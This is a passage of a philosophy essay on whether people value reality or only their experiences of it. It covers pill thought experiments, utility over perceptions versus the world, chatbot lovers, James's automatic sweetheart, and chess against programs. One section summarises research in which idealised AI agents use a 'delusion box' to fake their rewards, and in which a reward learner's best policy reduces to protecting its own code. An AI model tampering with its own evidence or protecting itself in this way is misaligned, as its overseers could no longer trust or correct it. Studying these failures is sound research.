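One commenter proposes a choice between a friend's survival and your belief that he survived. Your best friend is dying, and you can use only one of two pills. If he swallows Pill A, he recovers but gives off a pheromone that leaves you convinced for life that he died, and you never meet again. If you swallow Pill B, he dies, but you are convinced for life that he recovered and moved to another planet. In the commenter's version, Pill B also causes occasional hallucinations of pleasant conversations with him. The version here leaves them out because someone objected that hallucinations indistinguishable from the friend would be as sapient as he is.

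Now suppose either pill can fail. Pill A has a 0.8 probability of curing your friend, and if it fails he dies. You believe he is dead whether or not it works. Pill B has a 0.9 probability of convincing you he is alive, though he dies in either case, and if it fails you know he is dead. The table gives the expected utility of each pill for three invented utility functions.

| Utility function | Pill A | Pill B |
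|---|---|---|
| **Belief-based:** 10 if you believe he is alive | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| **World-based:** 10 if he is alive | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0 |
| **Hybrid:** 6 if he is alive, 1 if you believe he is, 3 more if both | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

With the world-based function, you choose Pill A however unlikely it is to work, because Pill B can't save your friend. With the hybrid function, you choose Pill A if its chance of working is above 0.15. The commenter presumes you would choose Pill A, and concludes that you want your friend to be healthy and don't just want to believe that he is.

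The hybrid result depends heavily on how much your friend's life counts when you don't know about it. The earlier weights for a scientist's discovery were 2 for the experience alone and 1 for the real object alone. With those weights, Pill A would be worth 0.8 and Pill B 1.8, so you would let your friend die for a comforting belief. But your friend has a life of his own to enjoy, which is a good reason to give his survival more weight than an unobserved screensaver in a closed room. Neither pill gives you both a living friend and the belief that he is alive, so the case tests whether you care about anything outside your own mind, but not whether you place extra value on having both. Even a hedonist would choose Pill A if she counted her friend's pleasures as well as her own.

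An egoist can object that you choose Pill A only because you would feel terrible while swallowing Pill B. But that guilt lasts only until the pill takes effect, while the grief after Pill A lasts for life. If the guilt subtracts 5, the belief-based function still gives Pill B a value of 9 − 5 = 4 and Pill A a value of 0. The egoist could assume much worse guilt, or say that people count only how they feel at the moment of choosing. In the second case, though, one choice feels better than the other because your friend would survive. You would be using a feeling to judge what happens to him, not how you will feel.

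Another commenter asks whether you would kill someone for $100 if you would then forget it and could never find out. One person replied that he knew many people who would probably agree for $100,000. Their high price is evidence against egoism, because an agent who cared only about its own experiences would want just enough money to make up for the unpleasant time before it forgot. That doesn't seem to require $100,000, though people may also ask for more because they suspect the offer isn't what it seems.

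### An agent has only its sense data

A commenter raised a stronger objection to de Blanc, arguing that an agent knows about the world only through its senses, if its access to its own internal state counts as a sense. Before the agent can apply a utility function to the world, it has to reconstruct the world from its perceptions. So any utility function over the world that the agent can calculate is also a function of its perceptions.

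To assess this, it helps to write the two kinds of calculation side by side. The world-based agent gives each action the value

Σ P(*w* | *h*, *a*) U(*w*)

and the perception-based agent gives it the value

Σ P(*o* | *h*, *a*) V(*o*)

The action is *a*, and *h* is the history of everything the agent has done and observed so far. In the first formula, *w* is a complete way the world might turn out and U(*w*) is its utility. In the second, *o* is a possible sequence of future observations and V(*o*) is the utility of making them. In both, P is the agent's probability and the sum runs over all possibilities.

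Suppose a gardener tends an orchid in a locked greenhouse. She can't see it, but a light outside is green if the orchid is alive and red if it is dead. The heater has broken. She can do nothing, repair the heater, or stick green film over the light. Let U be 1 if the orchid lives and 0 if it dies, and let V be 1 if she sees a green light and 0 if she doesn't.

| Action | Chance that the orchid lives (world-based value) | Chance of a green light (perception-based value) |
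|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Repair the heater** | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Cover the light with film** | 0.1 | 1 |

Without the film, the two calculations always lead the gardener to the same choice, so nobody watching her could tell which one she was using. With the film, she would repair the heater if she used the first and cover the light if she used the second. The two formulas can lead to different choices like this whenever an agent can tamper with its own evidence.

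The commenter could reply that V should take her actions into account. A green light would then count for 1 if she had left it alone, but only 0.1 if she had covered it. This works in general. Let the value of a record of actions and observations be the expected U of the world given that record:

V(*h*, *a*, *o*) = Σ P(*w* | *h*, *a*, *o*) U(*w*)

Averaging this over the observations gives exactly the world-based value. So the commenter is right that every usable utility function is equivalent to some function of what the agent has done and observed. But the gardener needs U to work out the new V, and she cares about the record only as evidence about the orchid. Jurors likewise base their verdict only on the testimony and exhibits, but the verdict is about what the defendant did.

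The equivalence also assumes that the record is accurate. Suppose the gardener can take a pill to forget that she covered the light. The plan to cover it and forget is worth 1 if she judges it by what she will remember, but 0.1 if she judges it by what she knows now, since the orchid will probably die. An agent can care about real things if it judges plans by its present beliefs about their effects. Only someone who judged Pill B by the beliefs it would produce would be tempted to take it.

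### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau study the equivalent of the green film for a much more capable agent. They start with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which no real computer could run. They add a "delusion box" between the agent and its environment. Every observation passes through the box, and the agent can program it to turn any observation into any other. At first the box leaves observations unchanged.

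They compare four agents, which differ in what they maximise and in how they weight the future:

- A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward signal that arrives as part of its observations.
- A goal-seeking agent gets utility 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible.

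Ring and Orseau argue that the first three will use the box. They offer arguments, not full proofs, but the reasoning for the reinforcement learner is short. Let *p* be its probability that its environment contains a delusion box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it, where 1 is the maximum. Using the box is worth at least *p*, because a working box can always deliver a reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. So it uses the box once

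*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

If honest effort earns an average reward of 0.5, the agent starts using the box by the time it is about 67% sure the box exists. If honest effort earns 0.9, the threshold is about 91%. An agent that explores its environment can become surer than that, so higher rewards for honest effort only delay the switch.

Ring and Orseau define the goal-seeking agent's goal entirely by its observations, though its name might suggest that it wants something real. It programs the box to show the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. The prediction seeker makes the box show something predictable. Both agents can then no longer observe the world, while the reinforcement learner can fake its reward and still see what is going on.

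The knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone. It wrote the box's program, so the output can't teach it anything about the environment outside. Its utility also depends only on its history, so not every agent with that kind of utility function deludes itself. A scientist who wanted only to learn would have a similar reason to refuse Stock's pill. But a knowledge-seeking agent values a friend or a lover only as a source of information.

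Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. In a simple case, the reinforcement learner's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because once the box supplies the maximum reward, the learner has nothing left to do except protect itself.

### Calculating utility from a model

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proposes a design for agents that wouldn't delude themselves. He illustrates the idea with his dogs. He can't see them, but he thinks they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and he cares that they are. He judges their well-being from his mental model of the world, not directly from what he sees, and he would avoid any delusion that kept the model from being accurate. He can still enjoy a film because he knows it is make-believe and doesn't update his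 beliefs about the real world from it.

Hibbard's artificial agent works in two steps. It first finds the most probable model of its environment, *q*, given its history *h* of actions and observations. It then calculates

*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u*(*h*, *z*)

where *z* is a possible history of the model's internal states, including ones the agent never observes. The sum has the same form as the world-based calculation, with the states of the model standing in for the world. Hibbard agrees that utility is then a function of the agent's history. The important difference, he says, is that the history has to include the agent's actions, because otherwise it couldn't take account of having blocked its own view. In a later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard keeps this approach and points out that such a function has to depend on the entire history, since the model does.

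Hibbard tests the idea on a small example. The environment has three on-off variables, and the agent can observe two of them. It gets utility 1 whenever its action matches the third. The variables follow a fixed rule, except that one of them breaks the rule one time in a hundred. The agent can also replace its observations with whatever it likes. Doing so would gain it nothing, since its utility doesn't depend on what it sees, and it would miss the exceptions, so its guesses about the hidden variable would gradually get worse. He proves that this agent will leave its observations alone, but says that he is arguing from examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents.

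The example is also narrower than his feeling for his dogs. The agent's actions have no effect on the three variables, so it can only guess. It wants accurate observations because they help it guess correctly. Hibbard notes that if the environment never broke its rule, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need observations. Similarly, someone with the world-based function in the two-pill case accepts a false belief for life, because a true one wouldn't help her friend. A model-based utility function keeps an agent from accepting an illusion in place of the thing it values, but doesn't make the agent want to experience that thing. A hybrid theorist has to add the experience separately, as the third row of the pill table does.

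Hibbard also argues that, under some common assumptions, an agent that could rewrite its own utility function would choose not to, because it would judge the change by the function it already had. Such an agent would refuse the treatment that made Dora want only the experience machine's experiences.

The design depends on the agent having a good model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard remarks that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head trying to dry his hair. The designer also has to describe what the agent should value before knowing what the agent's model will contain. An instruction to keep John Smith healthy works only if the agent can find something in its model that matches John Smith and his health. If it can't, the agent fails or has to keep looking.

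### What "a real lover" refers to

Finding a match once may not be enough, because an agent can learn that its picture of the world was wrong. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and no longer knows how to tell whether the region is at that temperature. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

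Perception-determined utility functions avoid the crisis because the possible sensory signals stay the same whatever theory the agent believes. De Blanc still finds these functions unsatisfactory, because people who build agents care about what the agents do to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

De Blanc tries instead to translate the old goal into the agent's new model of the world. In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program looks for a match between the two models such that both predict the effects of moving, and what the agent will see, about equally well. In the best match it found, each end corresponds to the same end in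 the other model, and the new middle location corresponds about half to each of the two old inner ones. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as one would expect.

The answer is clear because the goal was at one end. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location from the left, the same match would give utility 1 to the new second location and about 0.5 to the new middle one. It isn't obvious that standing in the middle should count as half of what the agent wanted. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

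In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth finds the same difficulty in human values. He wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to him. He infers their happiness from the raw data of his senses, as he infers trees and cars, and he calls such things latent variables in a person's model of the world. But the model may contain things that don't exist. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants them to be happy, not just to think they are, and there may be no fact about the world that would satisfy her. Wentworth asks how people can value the actual state of the world when they describe it in terms that may not refer to anything.

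He thinks some terms clearly do refer to real things. Trees form a pattern that even an alien with a very different picture of the world could recognise, because looking at one tree tells you about others. Similarly, the word "lover" seems to still refer to a real person after most scientific discoveries, as when a woman learns that her husband's body consists of quantum fields.

Love itself may be less secure. Suppose psychologists found that what people call love is a mixture of attachment, desire, habit and concern for the other person's good, and that these can occur separately. Beth's husband might have the attachment and the habit but no concern for her good. There may then be no answer to whether he loves her in the sense she wanted until she decides which of these she cared about. Her preference was vague but coherent, and she would still have good reason to reject a husband who had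 none of them.

Valuing only pleasure doesn't entirely avoid this problem. An artificial agent's reward signal is one of a fixed set of inputs, but human pleasure may not be so simple. The dispute over whether all pleasures share a feeling suggests as much. If "pleasure" referred to several different brain processes, someone who wanted only pleasure would also have to decide which of them she had meant.

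Wentworth adds that his values depend on what goes on inside things that look the same, such as whether a smiling person is happy or has a face stuck in a grin. A woman who wants a partner who loves her may never have asked whether a partner without feelings could count, because everyone who had treated her lovingly had feelings.

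## What is missing when the partner is a chatbot that feels nothing

Suppose that Martha exchanges messages every day with Leo, a chatbot that has no experiences. Nothing Leo does will ever reveal this, because nobody could tell its words and conduct from those of a man who loves her. It remembers her sister's birthday, argues with her about politics and acts hurt for a day after an unkind remark.

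Martha can't hold Leo's hand, but people also love each other over long distances. Paul, for example, loves Martha, is working for years at a research station in Antarctica, and would send her exactly the same messages as Leo. If Martha is worse off with Leo, it must be because Paul means what he writes and nobody means what Leo writes.

The answer may depend on what she knows. If Martha knows that Leo feels nothing, his messages will probably please her less than Paul's would, so even a hedonist can explain why she is worse off. If she doesn't know, her experience is the same with Leo as with Paul, and a mental-state theorist has to say she is equally well off. She might instead have chosen Leo with full information, then taken a pill to erase the memory of choosing. Her days would now feel like those of someone who never knew, but nobody would have tricked her. If she is still missing something,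 the problem can't just be deception. Yudkowsky would presumably say she is still missing something, since he wouldn't enter a holodeck even with a pill to forget where he was.

Preference theorists could disagree about the Martha who has forgotten. She wants Leo to love her, as Beth wants her husband to, and that desire isn't satisfied. But she also got what she asked for when she took the pill. If desires that people no longer have don't count, as Heathwood's example of the birthday music suggests, only her present desire matters, and she would be better off with Paul.

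### James's automatic sweetheart

The philosopher William James, in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), describes an "automatic sweetheart", a soulless body that nobody could distinguish from a living woman. It laughs, talks, blushes and nurses its lover as tactfully as if it had a soul. James says that nobody would regard it as a full equivalent, because people crave inward sympathy and recognition, and value kind treatment mainly as a sign of the consciousness they believe lies behind it.

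The example embarrassed James because he was a pragmatist. To find out what a belief means, pragmatists ask what difference its truth would make to anyone's experience. In an earlier lecture, James had said that people might regard "God" and "matter" as two words for the same thing, as long as they implied no difference in the future. As soon as he had given the lecture, he thought of the sweetheart as a parallel case and noticed a flaw. A woman with a soul and an automaton without one would always behave identically, so by his own test the two should have been equivalent, yet he was sure that everyone would choose the woman.

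James answers that the lover's own satisfaction is a consequence too. Believing that a sweetheart is an automaton "would not work", because the belief leaves the lover's craving for sympathy unsatisfied. He thinks a universe without God disappoints people in the same way.

This explains why Martha might be unhappy if she knew about Leo, but not what she loses if she doesn't. If she doesn't know, she believes that Leo loves her, and the belief satisfies her completely. James wouldn't call it true, because he insists that a satisfying belief is still false if the reality it refers to is missing. But his appeal to satisfaction doesn't show why her false belief should be worse for her than a true one. His description of the craving is more helpful. People crave another person's sympathy, and Martha doesn't have that, however satisfied she feels. James attributes the craving to "our egoism", although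 its object is in somebody else's mind.

The American philosopher E. A. Singer replied to James that behaviour is all we ever meant by mind. If Singer was right, a sweetheart who always behaves as if she had a soul has one, in the only sense of the word. The sweetheart James described would be an ordinary woman, and he would be wrong to deny it. Martha would have no reason to worry about Leo, even if she knew how it worked.

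People who hide what they feel are a problem for Singer's view. A man may have a headache all day without mentioning it, and it still hurts. Singer could answer that the man would behave differently in other circumstances, for instance by accepting an aspirin if someone offered him one. But the man wants the aspirin because of the pain, and he wants to be rid of the pain, not his readiness to accept aspirin.

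David Levy defended a similar view in *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007). Alan Turing proposed that if a machine appears intelligent, we should assume that it is. Levy extends this to emotions, and argues that a robot pet that "cries" for attention expresses its own form of emotion, as a baby does. Jollimore replies in *This Endless Space between the Words* (2015) that a doll with a tape player and a timer inside could cry whenever someone left it alone, and nobody would think it was suffering. He finds Turing's proposal more plausible for intelligence, because emotions, unlike intelligence, can be insincere.

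The doll doesn't settle much, since Levy could say that its behaviour is too limited. A doll that had a hundred different cries, stopped crying when someone guessed what was wrong and sulked the next day would be harder to dismiss. Jollimore's point about sincerity is harder to answer. A good enough actor can behave lovingly for years without feeling any love, so loving behaviour and love are different things even in people.

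### Could a perfect imitation feel nothing?

One can accept that experience is more than behaviour and still doubt that Leo could exist. To answer as a loving man would, for years and on any subject, a program may have to work out what he would remember, fear and hope for. Doing this in enough detail might itself amount to having a mind with feelings. The commenter who objected that a hallucinated friend would be as sapient as the real one made a similar point. In that case, a Leo who feels nothing is impossible, and intuitions about him may not be good evidence.

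A program could avoid working anything out by looking up every reply in an enormous list. If Martha might send any of a thousand messages at each turn, there are 1000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ possible conversations after 30 turns. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build such a list. Still, it is hard to believe that looking up replies would produce feelings, so giving the right replies doesn't seem to guarantee having them. The objection is more convincing when it is about a partner that someone could actually build.

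The example works even if Leo is imperfect. Leo only has to convince Martha, and people become attached to much simpler things. *Ethics of robot sex* (2012) cites the fad for the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet that no one took for a person, as evidence that a machine needs little sophistication to engage its user's feelings.

A mind that can imitate love also need not feel it. Suppose that Leo's program is a mind, but one like a bored actor who chooses each tender phrase because it suits the part. Then the program has experiences, but it still does not love Martha. The objection would show that a perfect imitation of love must have some experience behind it, but not that this experience must include love.

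In practice, we may be unable to tell whether a partner like Leo feels anything. Jollimore thinks this is true of Samantha, the operating system that a lonely man called Theodore falls in love with in Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013). He argues that people should avoid hurting such a being in case it can suffer, and should probably avoid romance with it in case it can't love.

Whether doubt is a good reason to avoid the romance depends on the alternatives. With the earlier weights for the hybrid view, an ordinary joy was worth 2 by itself and 10 with its real object. If *p* is the probability that the partner really loves Martha, the expected value of the relationship to her is

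2(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 2 + 8*p*

If *p* is 0.25, this comes to 4, which is much less than the 10 she would get from a love she could be sure of, but more than nothing. Jollimore's advice makes sense for someone who could find a human partner, but for someone who couldn't, only if a mistaken joy is worth nothing or being fooled is bad enough to outweigh it.

### What Martha loses

Jollimore wants his lover to love him back, to be glad when they meet after time apart and to be a little sad when something goes wrong for him. He also wants to give her pleasure, to listen to music with her and to have her understand him. None of this would be possible if she had no experiences, so Leo can't offer Martha any of it. But people can have some of these things without the others, so we can ask how much each one matters.

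Imagine that Paul is fond of Martha, understands her better than anyone, and writes to her because he wants to. She can make him happy, but he isn't in love with her, and she knows it. Many people have been in her position and found it miserable, so being loved back seems to matter separately from these other things. A hedonist will say that only the misery is bad. But if Paul pretended to love her and she never found out, she wouldn't be miserable, and Jollimore would still say that the relationship lacked something extremely important.

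Being known is harder to separate from being loved. Leo stores everything Martha has written and predicts her moods better than her mother can. If that is what knowing her means, Leo knows her very well. She may also want someone to be aware of her. Yet a stranger who read her diaries and understood them perfectly would be aware of her, and she would probably feel exposed, not less alone. Being known seems worth wanting mainly when it comes from someone who cares. Love without understanding is also incomplete, since a man who adored Martha but misunderstood her would partly be in love with someone he had made up.

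Jollimore thinks lovers should know each other. Theodore learns that Samantha is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them, and he realises how little of her life he has seen. Martha's position is stranger because Leo has no life for her to know. She thinks she has learned about his childhood and the brother he lost, but neither existed.

When Leo told her of the brother's death, Martha stayed up all night writing to him, but she comforted nobody. Nozick writes in *The Examined Life* that a lover's well-being is tied up with their beloved's. Religious love may show how much of love remains without being able to benefit the beloved. On some traditional views, God knows and loves each believer but is already perfectly happy, so nothing a believer does can make God better off. Believers don't seem to find this love empty. Between two people, though, it would be a serious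 loss if one could never help the other.

Someone who thinks only experiences matter can agree that this loss is real, because Paul would have enjoyed the correspondence too. If Martha and Paul each got enjoyment worth 10, the total would be 20 with Paul and 10 with Leo. But the missing 10 would have been Paul's, so someone with this view can't say that Martha herself is worse off with Leo.

In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, false belief is nearly the only thing wrong with Roxane's romance. She falls in love with the author of letters she thinks are from the handsome Christian. They are from Cyrano, who loves her and knows her well. It would have been better for her to find out sooner, but she still seems better off than Martha, because the man who wrote to her did love her. If Martha knew what Leo was, she would have no false belief about it but would still have nobody who loved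 her, so false belief is at most part of what is wrong.

A true belief may not be enough either. Jollimore thinks Theodore wants it to be true that someone cares for him, and wants this to be the reason he feels less lonely. Suppose a shy neighbour secretly loves Martha while Leo sends the messages. Her belief that somebody loves her is then true, but the neighbour's love has nothing to do with the comfort she feels.

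### A partner made to order

A columnist in UnHerd (2023) tried the companion app Replika and found its chatbot, Kai, hopelessly submissive. Users can vote each message up or down, and the columnist doubted that anyone could get much satisfaction from a relationship formed this way. That is a fair complaint about Kai, but it doesn't apply to Leo. If nobody can tell Leo's conduct from a loving man's, Leo will sometimes refuse her things and might even end the relationship, as a loving man might.

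To see whether a partner's freedom to refuse matters, we need a partner who has feelings but lacks that freedom. Suppose a company makes Adam to Martha's specifications. Adam is conscious, loves and understands her, and can be happy or unhappy. But the company designed him to love her, and he can't stop.

In *From Sex Robots to Love Robots*, Nyholm and Frank (2017) set out a "job description" for a robot that could take part in mutual love. They conclude that such love is possible in principle but hard to achieve. They use three common ideas about love: that lovers are a good match, that they value each other as irreplaceable individuals, and that they are committed to each other. Nyholm, Danaher and Earp (2021) also discuss these ideas in *The Technological Future of Love*.

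Adam's makers gave him tastes that suit Martha, so he looks like a good match. But in an interview with the University of Michigan, Nyholm said that a robot would need values and likes of its own, and that the human would have to live up to them. If Adam likes Martha whatever she is like, she has nothing to live up to. It is also unclear whether he values her as an individual, since he would have loved whoever placed the order, or whether he is committed to her, since he has no choice about staying. Nyholm said that one could program a robot to follow someone around, but he considers commitment a bigger challenge.

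These are reasons to doubt that Adam's love is everything Martha might want, but they don't show that it isn't love. People don't choose whom they fall in love with. Evolution has disposed parents to love whichever child they have, and a father who couldn't stop loving his daughter wouldn't love her any less because of that.

We can vary Adam's origin and his freedom separately. Suppose his makers gave him his feelings, but he could lose them, or leave, as anyone else could. If he were still with Martha after ten years, his staying would mean a good deal. Now suppose he fell in love in the ordinary way, and a law then forbade him to leave. He would still love her, but she could no longer tell that from his staying. His freedom to refuse therefore seems to matter to her partly as evidence of his love. It matters to Adam for a different reason: his makers may have wronged him by creating him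 to serve someone. The columnist called companions like Kai emotional slaves, but the term fits Adam better because he has interests of his own.

Another worry is how easily people could replace such partners. *Online dating and love robots* asks whether trying to make a relationship work might come to seem as outdated as repairing a kettle. Martha could replace Leo or Adam instead of working on the relationship, but she could do the same with men she met through a dating app. The worry is about her commitment, so it would remain even if every partner were conscious.

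### Yudkowsky's argument from complexity

Yudkowsky has a separate objection to partners like Leo. His *Interpersonal Entanglement* responds to a joke that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls", by which he means nonsentient romantic partners, would greatly improve most people's lives. He sets aside sentient partners made for the purpose because he thinks they raise a different class of objections.

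Yudkowsky argues that romance is one of the most complicated things people do. It involves another human brain, and sympathy makes each lover smile when the other smiles and wince when the other winces. If people redirected the pleasure of romance to something simpler, they would lose the most complex enjoyment open to them. He compares this to eliminating boredom, sympathy or "values over nonsubjective reality", which would also make life simpler.

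Yudkowsky lists caring about nonsubjective reality separately, so his argument from complexity must differ from the claim that some values need a real object. The two can also lead to opposite conclusions. If a conscious partner suited Martha so well that they never disagreed and had nothing to work out, her love would have a real object, but Yudkowsky would presumably find the relationship too simple. Leo, on the other hand, is as moody and stubborn as any man, so Martha's side of the relationship is as complicated as it would be with Paul.

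A commenter on the essay similarly argued that a well-designed partner needn't be easy, just as a computer can be a demanding chess opponent. Yudkowsky could reply that two people are reacting to each other when Martha writes to Paul, and only one when she writes to Leo. That is a real difference in complexity, but it would matter to Martha only if she cared about something beyond her own experience.

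Much of the essay is about humanity rather than individual lovers. Yudkowsky observes that men and women didn't evolve to make each other happy. He imagines each sex retreating to its ideal partners until men and women become two separate species, which he finds sad. He would rather make small changes to people's behaviour or desires so that human couples get along better. He admits that he can't show why his wish for humanity to stay together should bind someone who doesn't share it.

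Someone could also make up for the lost complexity elsewhere. If Martha composed symphonies in the time she saved by avoiding a difficult marriage, her life might be more complex than before, but she would still have nobody who loved her.

### Comfort and fiction

Sotala (2023), in *In Defense of Chatbot Romance*, argues that a chatbot can meet some emotional needs without understanding anything, because people sometimes feel better without another person understanding them. He points out that a good listener often says little and mostly helps the speaker to think. People also benefit from keeping a journal, and in some kinds of therapy they learn to give themselves the understanding they lacked as children. Sotala discloses that he works for a company that makes coaching chatbots, though not ones he expects anyone to fall in love with.

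He also thinks this comfort can help people with human relationships. One man he quotes, Scott, said that his Replika companion, Sarina, gave him so much support that he wanted to treat his wife the same way. Sotala compares emotional needs to hunger. Someone who is less lonely may be less desperate on a date, just as someone who has eaten can be patient about the next meal. A chatbot romance may be worse than a good human one, but he thinks it is probably much better than an abusive one.

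The comfort is real whether or not the chatbot feels anything, and a hybrid theorist who gives some value to experience alone can accept this. But the comparison with a journal works best when the user knows what the chatbot is. Nobody who keeps a journal thinks it loves them, whereas Martha's comfort may depend on thinking that Leo loves her.

Sotala accepts that people need other humans for some kinds of understanding and support. He expects that when a chatbot can't meet such a need, people will notice because they feel frustrated, and will look elsewhere. That is plausible when the imitation is poor, but less so as the imitation improves. Martha feels no frustration with Leo, so she has no reason to look for anyone else.

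Another reply is that fiction moves people even though its characters don't exist. Sotala mentions that the novelist Philip Pullman described having to negotiate with one of his characters, the proud Mrs Coulter, to get her to spend time in a cave. *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (Krueger and Roberts, 2024) argues that people who talk to an artificial agent engage in elaborate make-believe, in which they pretend it has a life of its own and may imagine what it is doing when they aren't looking.

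If Martha knows what Leo is, this account explains how she can feel real grief over his brother without making a mistake, just as someone can cry at a film. If she doesn't know, the comparison fails because she isn't pretending. Even when she does know, being moved by a love story is different from being loved. A reader can weep over Cyrano's devotion to Roxane and still feel just as single. Martha can enjoy a story in which someone loves her, but with Paul she would actually be loved.

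### What users of AI companions say

*She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) draws on a survey of 204 people and interviews with 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika. Users of both liked humanlike qualities, such as emotional resonance and personalised replies, as well as qualities no human has, such as constant availability and endless tolerance. Participants formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities, and they found it hard to reconcile these relationships with social norms.

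Most of them therefore seem closer to the Martha who knows than to the one who doesn't. Their attachment counts against James's claim that nobody could take an automatic sweetheart seriously. It doesn't show that people would accept one as a full equivalent, which he also denied, since people can be deeply attached to something and still prefer a person. Heavy users are also the people most likely to have found chatbots satisfying, so their answers are weak evidence about those who tried one and gave up. Experiments that label the same message as coming from a human or from an AI test more directly whether the source matters.

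The users like inexhaustible tolerance, which also counts against the idea that everyone wants a partner who is free to refuse. Some people may want what the columnist disliked about Kai. Nyholm and colleagues worry that robot companions could lead people to think of love mainly as outward behaviour and to care less about what their partners feel. But they add that current ideas about love may make it hard to see what is good in other ways of relating.

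Jollimore accepts that some people may not care whether their companions are conscious, but he wonders why they would then want the imitation to be convincing. They could answer that they like tender and intelligent conversation for its own sake, as people like good acting without believing it. Someone who enjoys the companion while knowing what it is can give this answer, but Martha can't if she has to forget what Leo is before she can enjoy its messages.

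## Whether competitors, discoveries and worlds must be real

When people ask for a real opponent, a real discovery or a real world, they may want something different each time. The program Leo can't love Martha, because a lover has to have feelings. A similar program could beat her at chess, and it isn't obvious that a chess opponent needs feelings.

### Chess against a program

Yudkowsky worries in *Interpersonal Entanglement* that nonsentient lovers would turn romance into "an exclusively single-player game". A commenter asked whether chess against a computer counts as single-player, since the computer really is trying to beat you, even if it isn't sentient.

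A chess program searches for moves that lead to a win, and if you block one threat, it searches for another. A human opponent may offer less resistance. Suppose Nora's father lets her win by leaving his queen where she can take it. He has a mind, but he isn't trying to beat her, and if Nora found out, she would probably say she hadn't really won. She could say she had really won if she beat a program of about her own strength.

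The best programs now beat every human player, so if Nora can beat a program, somebody has usually weakened it. It might look fewer moves ahead but still choose the best move it finds, like a grandmaster who starts without a queen and then plays to win. Or it might track how she is doing and blunder whenever she falls behind, in which case beating it would be like beating her father.

Bernard Suits's definition of a game gives "single-player" a more exact meaning. In *Games and the Good*, where Hurka and Tasioulas disagree about why games are valuable, Hurka starts from Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The player has a goal that she could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, so a golfer can't carry the ball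 to the hole and drop it in. The player accepts the rules because they make the game possible, so a farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game.

A chess program follows the rules, but it doesn't accept them for the sake of having a game. So when Nora plays against it, only she is playing a game in Suits's sense, and Yudkowsky could fairly call that single-player. But a solo mountain climber is also the only player, and nobody thinks less of the climb because she had no opponent.

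### What makes a win worth having

Hurka argues that good games are valuable because they are difficult. Rock, paper, scissors has rules but hardly any challenge, and he doesn't think playing it has much value in itself. He measures one kind of difficulty with a model in which each goal a person reaches without relying on luck counts for 1, plus 1 for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose Nora wins by carrying out two plans, each of which took two smaller steps. The four steps count for 1 each, the two plans for 3 each and the win for 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected successes would count for only 7. If she carried out both plans but failed to win, her total would be 10.

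Nothing in this sum refers to her opponent. A program that made the same moves as a human rival would set her the same problems, and her win would come to 17 either way. Hurka describes a rival view, held by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, that much of a game's value lies in the aesthetic experience of one's own activity, such as its elegance. An elegant combination is just as elegant against a program, so this value doesn't seem to depend on a human opponent either.

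In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford argues that an activity is difficult for someone if it takes a lot of intense effort. This account can give a different result from Hurka's model. A master who beats the program in ten minutes shows more skill than Nora, who beat it after five exhausting hours, and may have carried out a more complicated plan. But on Bradford's account Nora's win was more difficult, because it took her more effort.

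Neither account gives weight to the opponent's effort in itself. That effort usually makes winning harder, but not always. A six-year-old may try desperately to beat the master, but nobody would congratulate the master on winning.

A rival's effort may make a win more valuable even when the game is already difficult. Suppose Nora wins two games with identical moves, one against a program and one against Ivan, who wanted to win and spent a month preparing for her. If Nora wanted to beat someone who was trying to win, beating the program can't satisfy that desire, however well the program plays.

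Part of this attraction isn't very admirable. Another commenter on *Interpersonal Entanglement* pointed out that a supervillain wants other people to fear and respect him, so a volcano lair would be boring if everybody had one. Yudkowsky replied that the wish to be better off than others is one of the few parts of human nature he would seriously consider eliminating. He wasn't sure that surrounding people with nonsentient inferiors would work instead, because people may not compete with things they don't regard as people. If Nora mainly wants Ivan to feel beaten, she needs him to have a mind, but a hybrid theorist doesn't have to think her satisfaction is worth much.

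She could also want a human opponent because she wants to play *with* someone. Two friends who meet every week for chess each choose to give the other a challenge. In his exchange with Hurka, Tasioulas argues that play, not achievement, is the main good of games. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both. If play is good, playing together may be a further good, and a program can't share it. A player with a strong program and no friends can achieve plenty, but she would still lack the good of playing together.

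### Experiments with the same opponent under different labels

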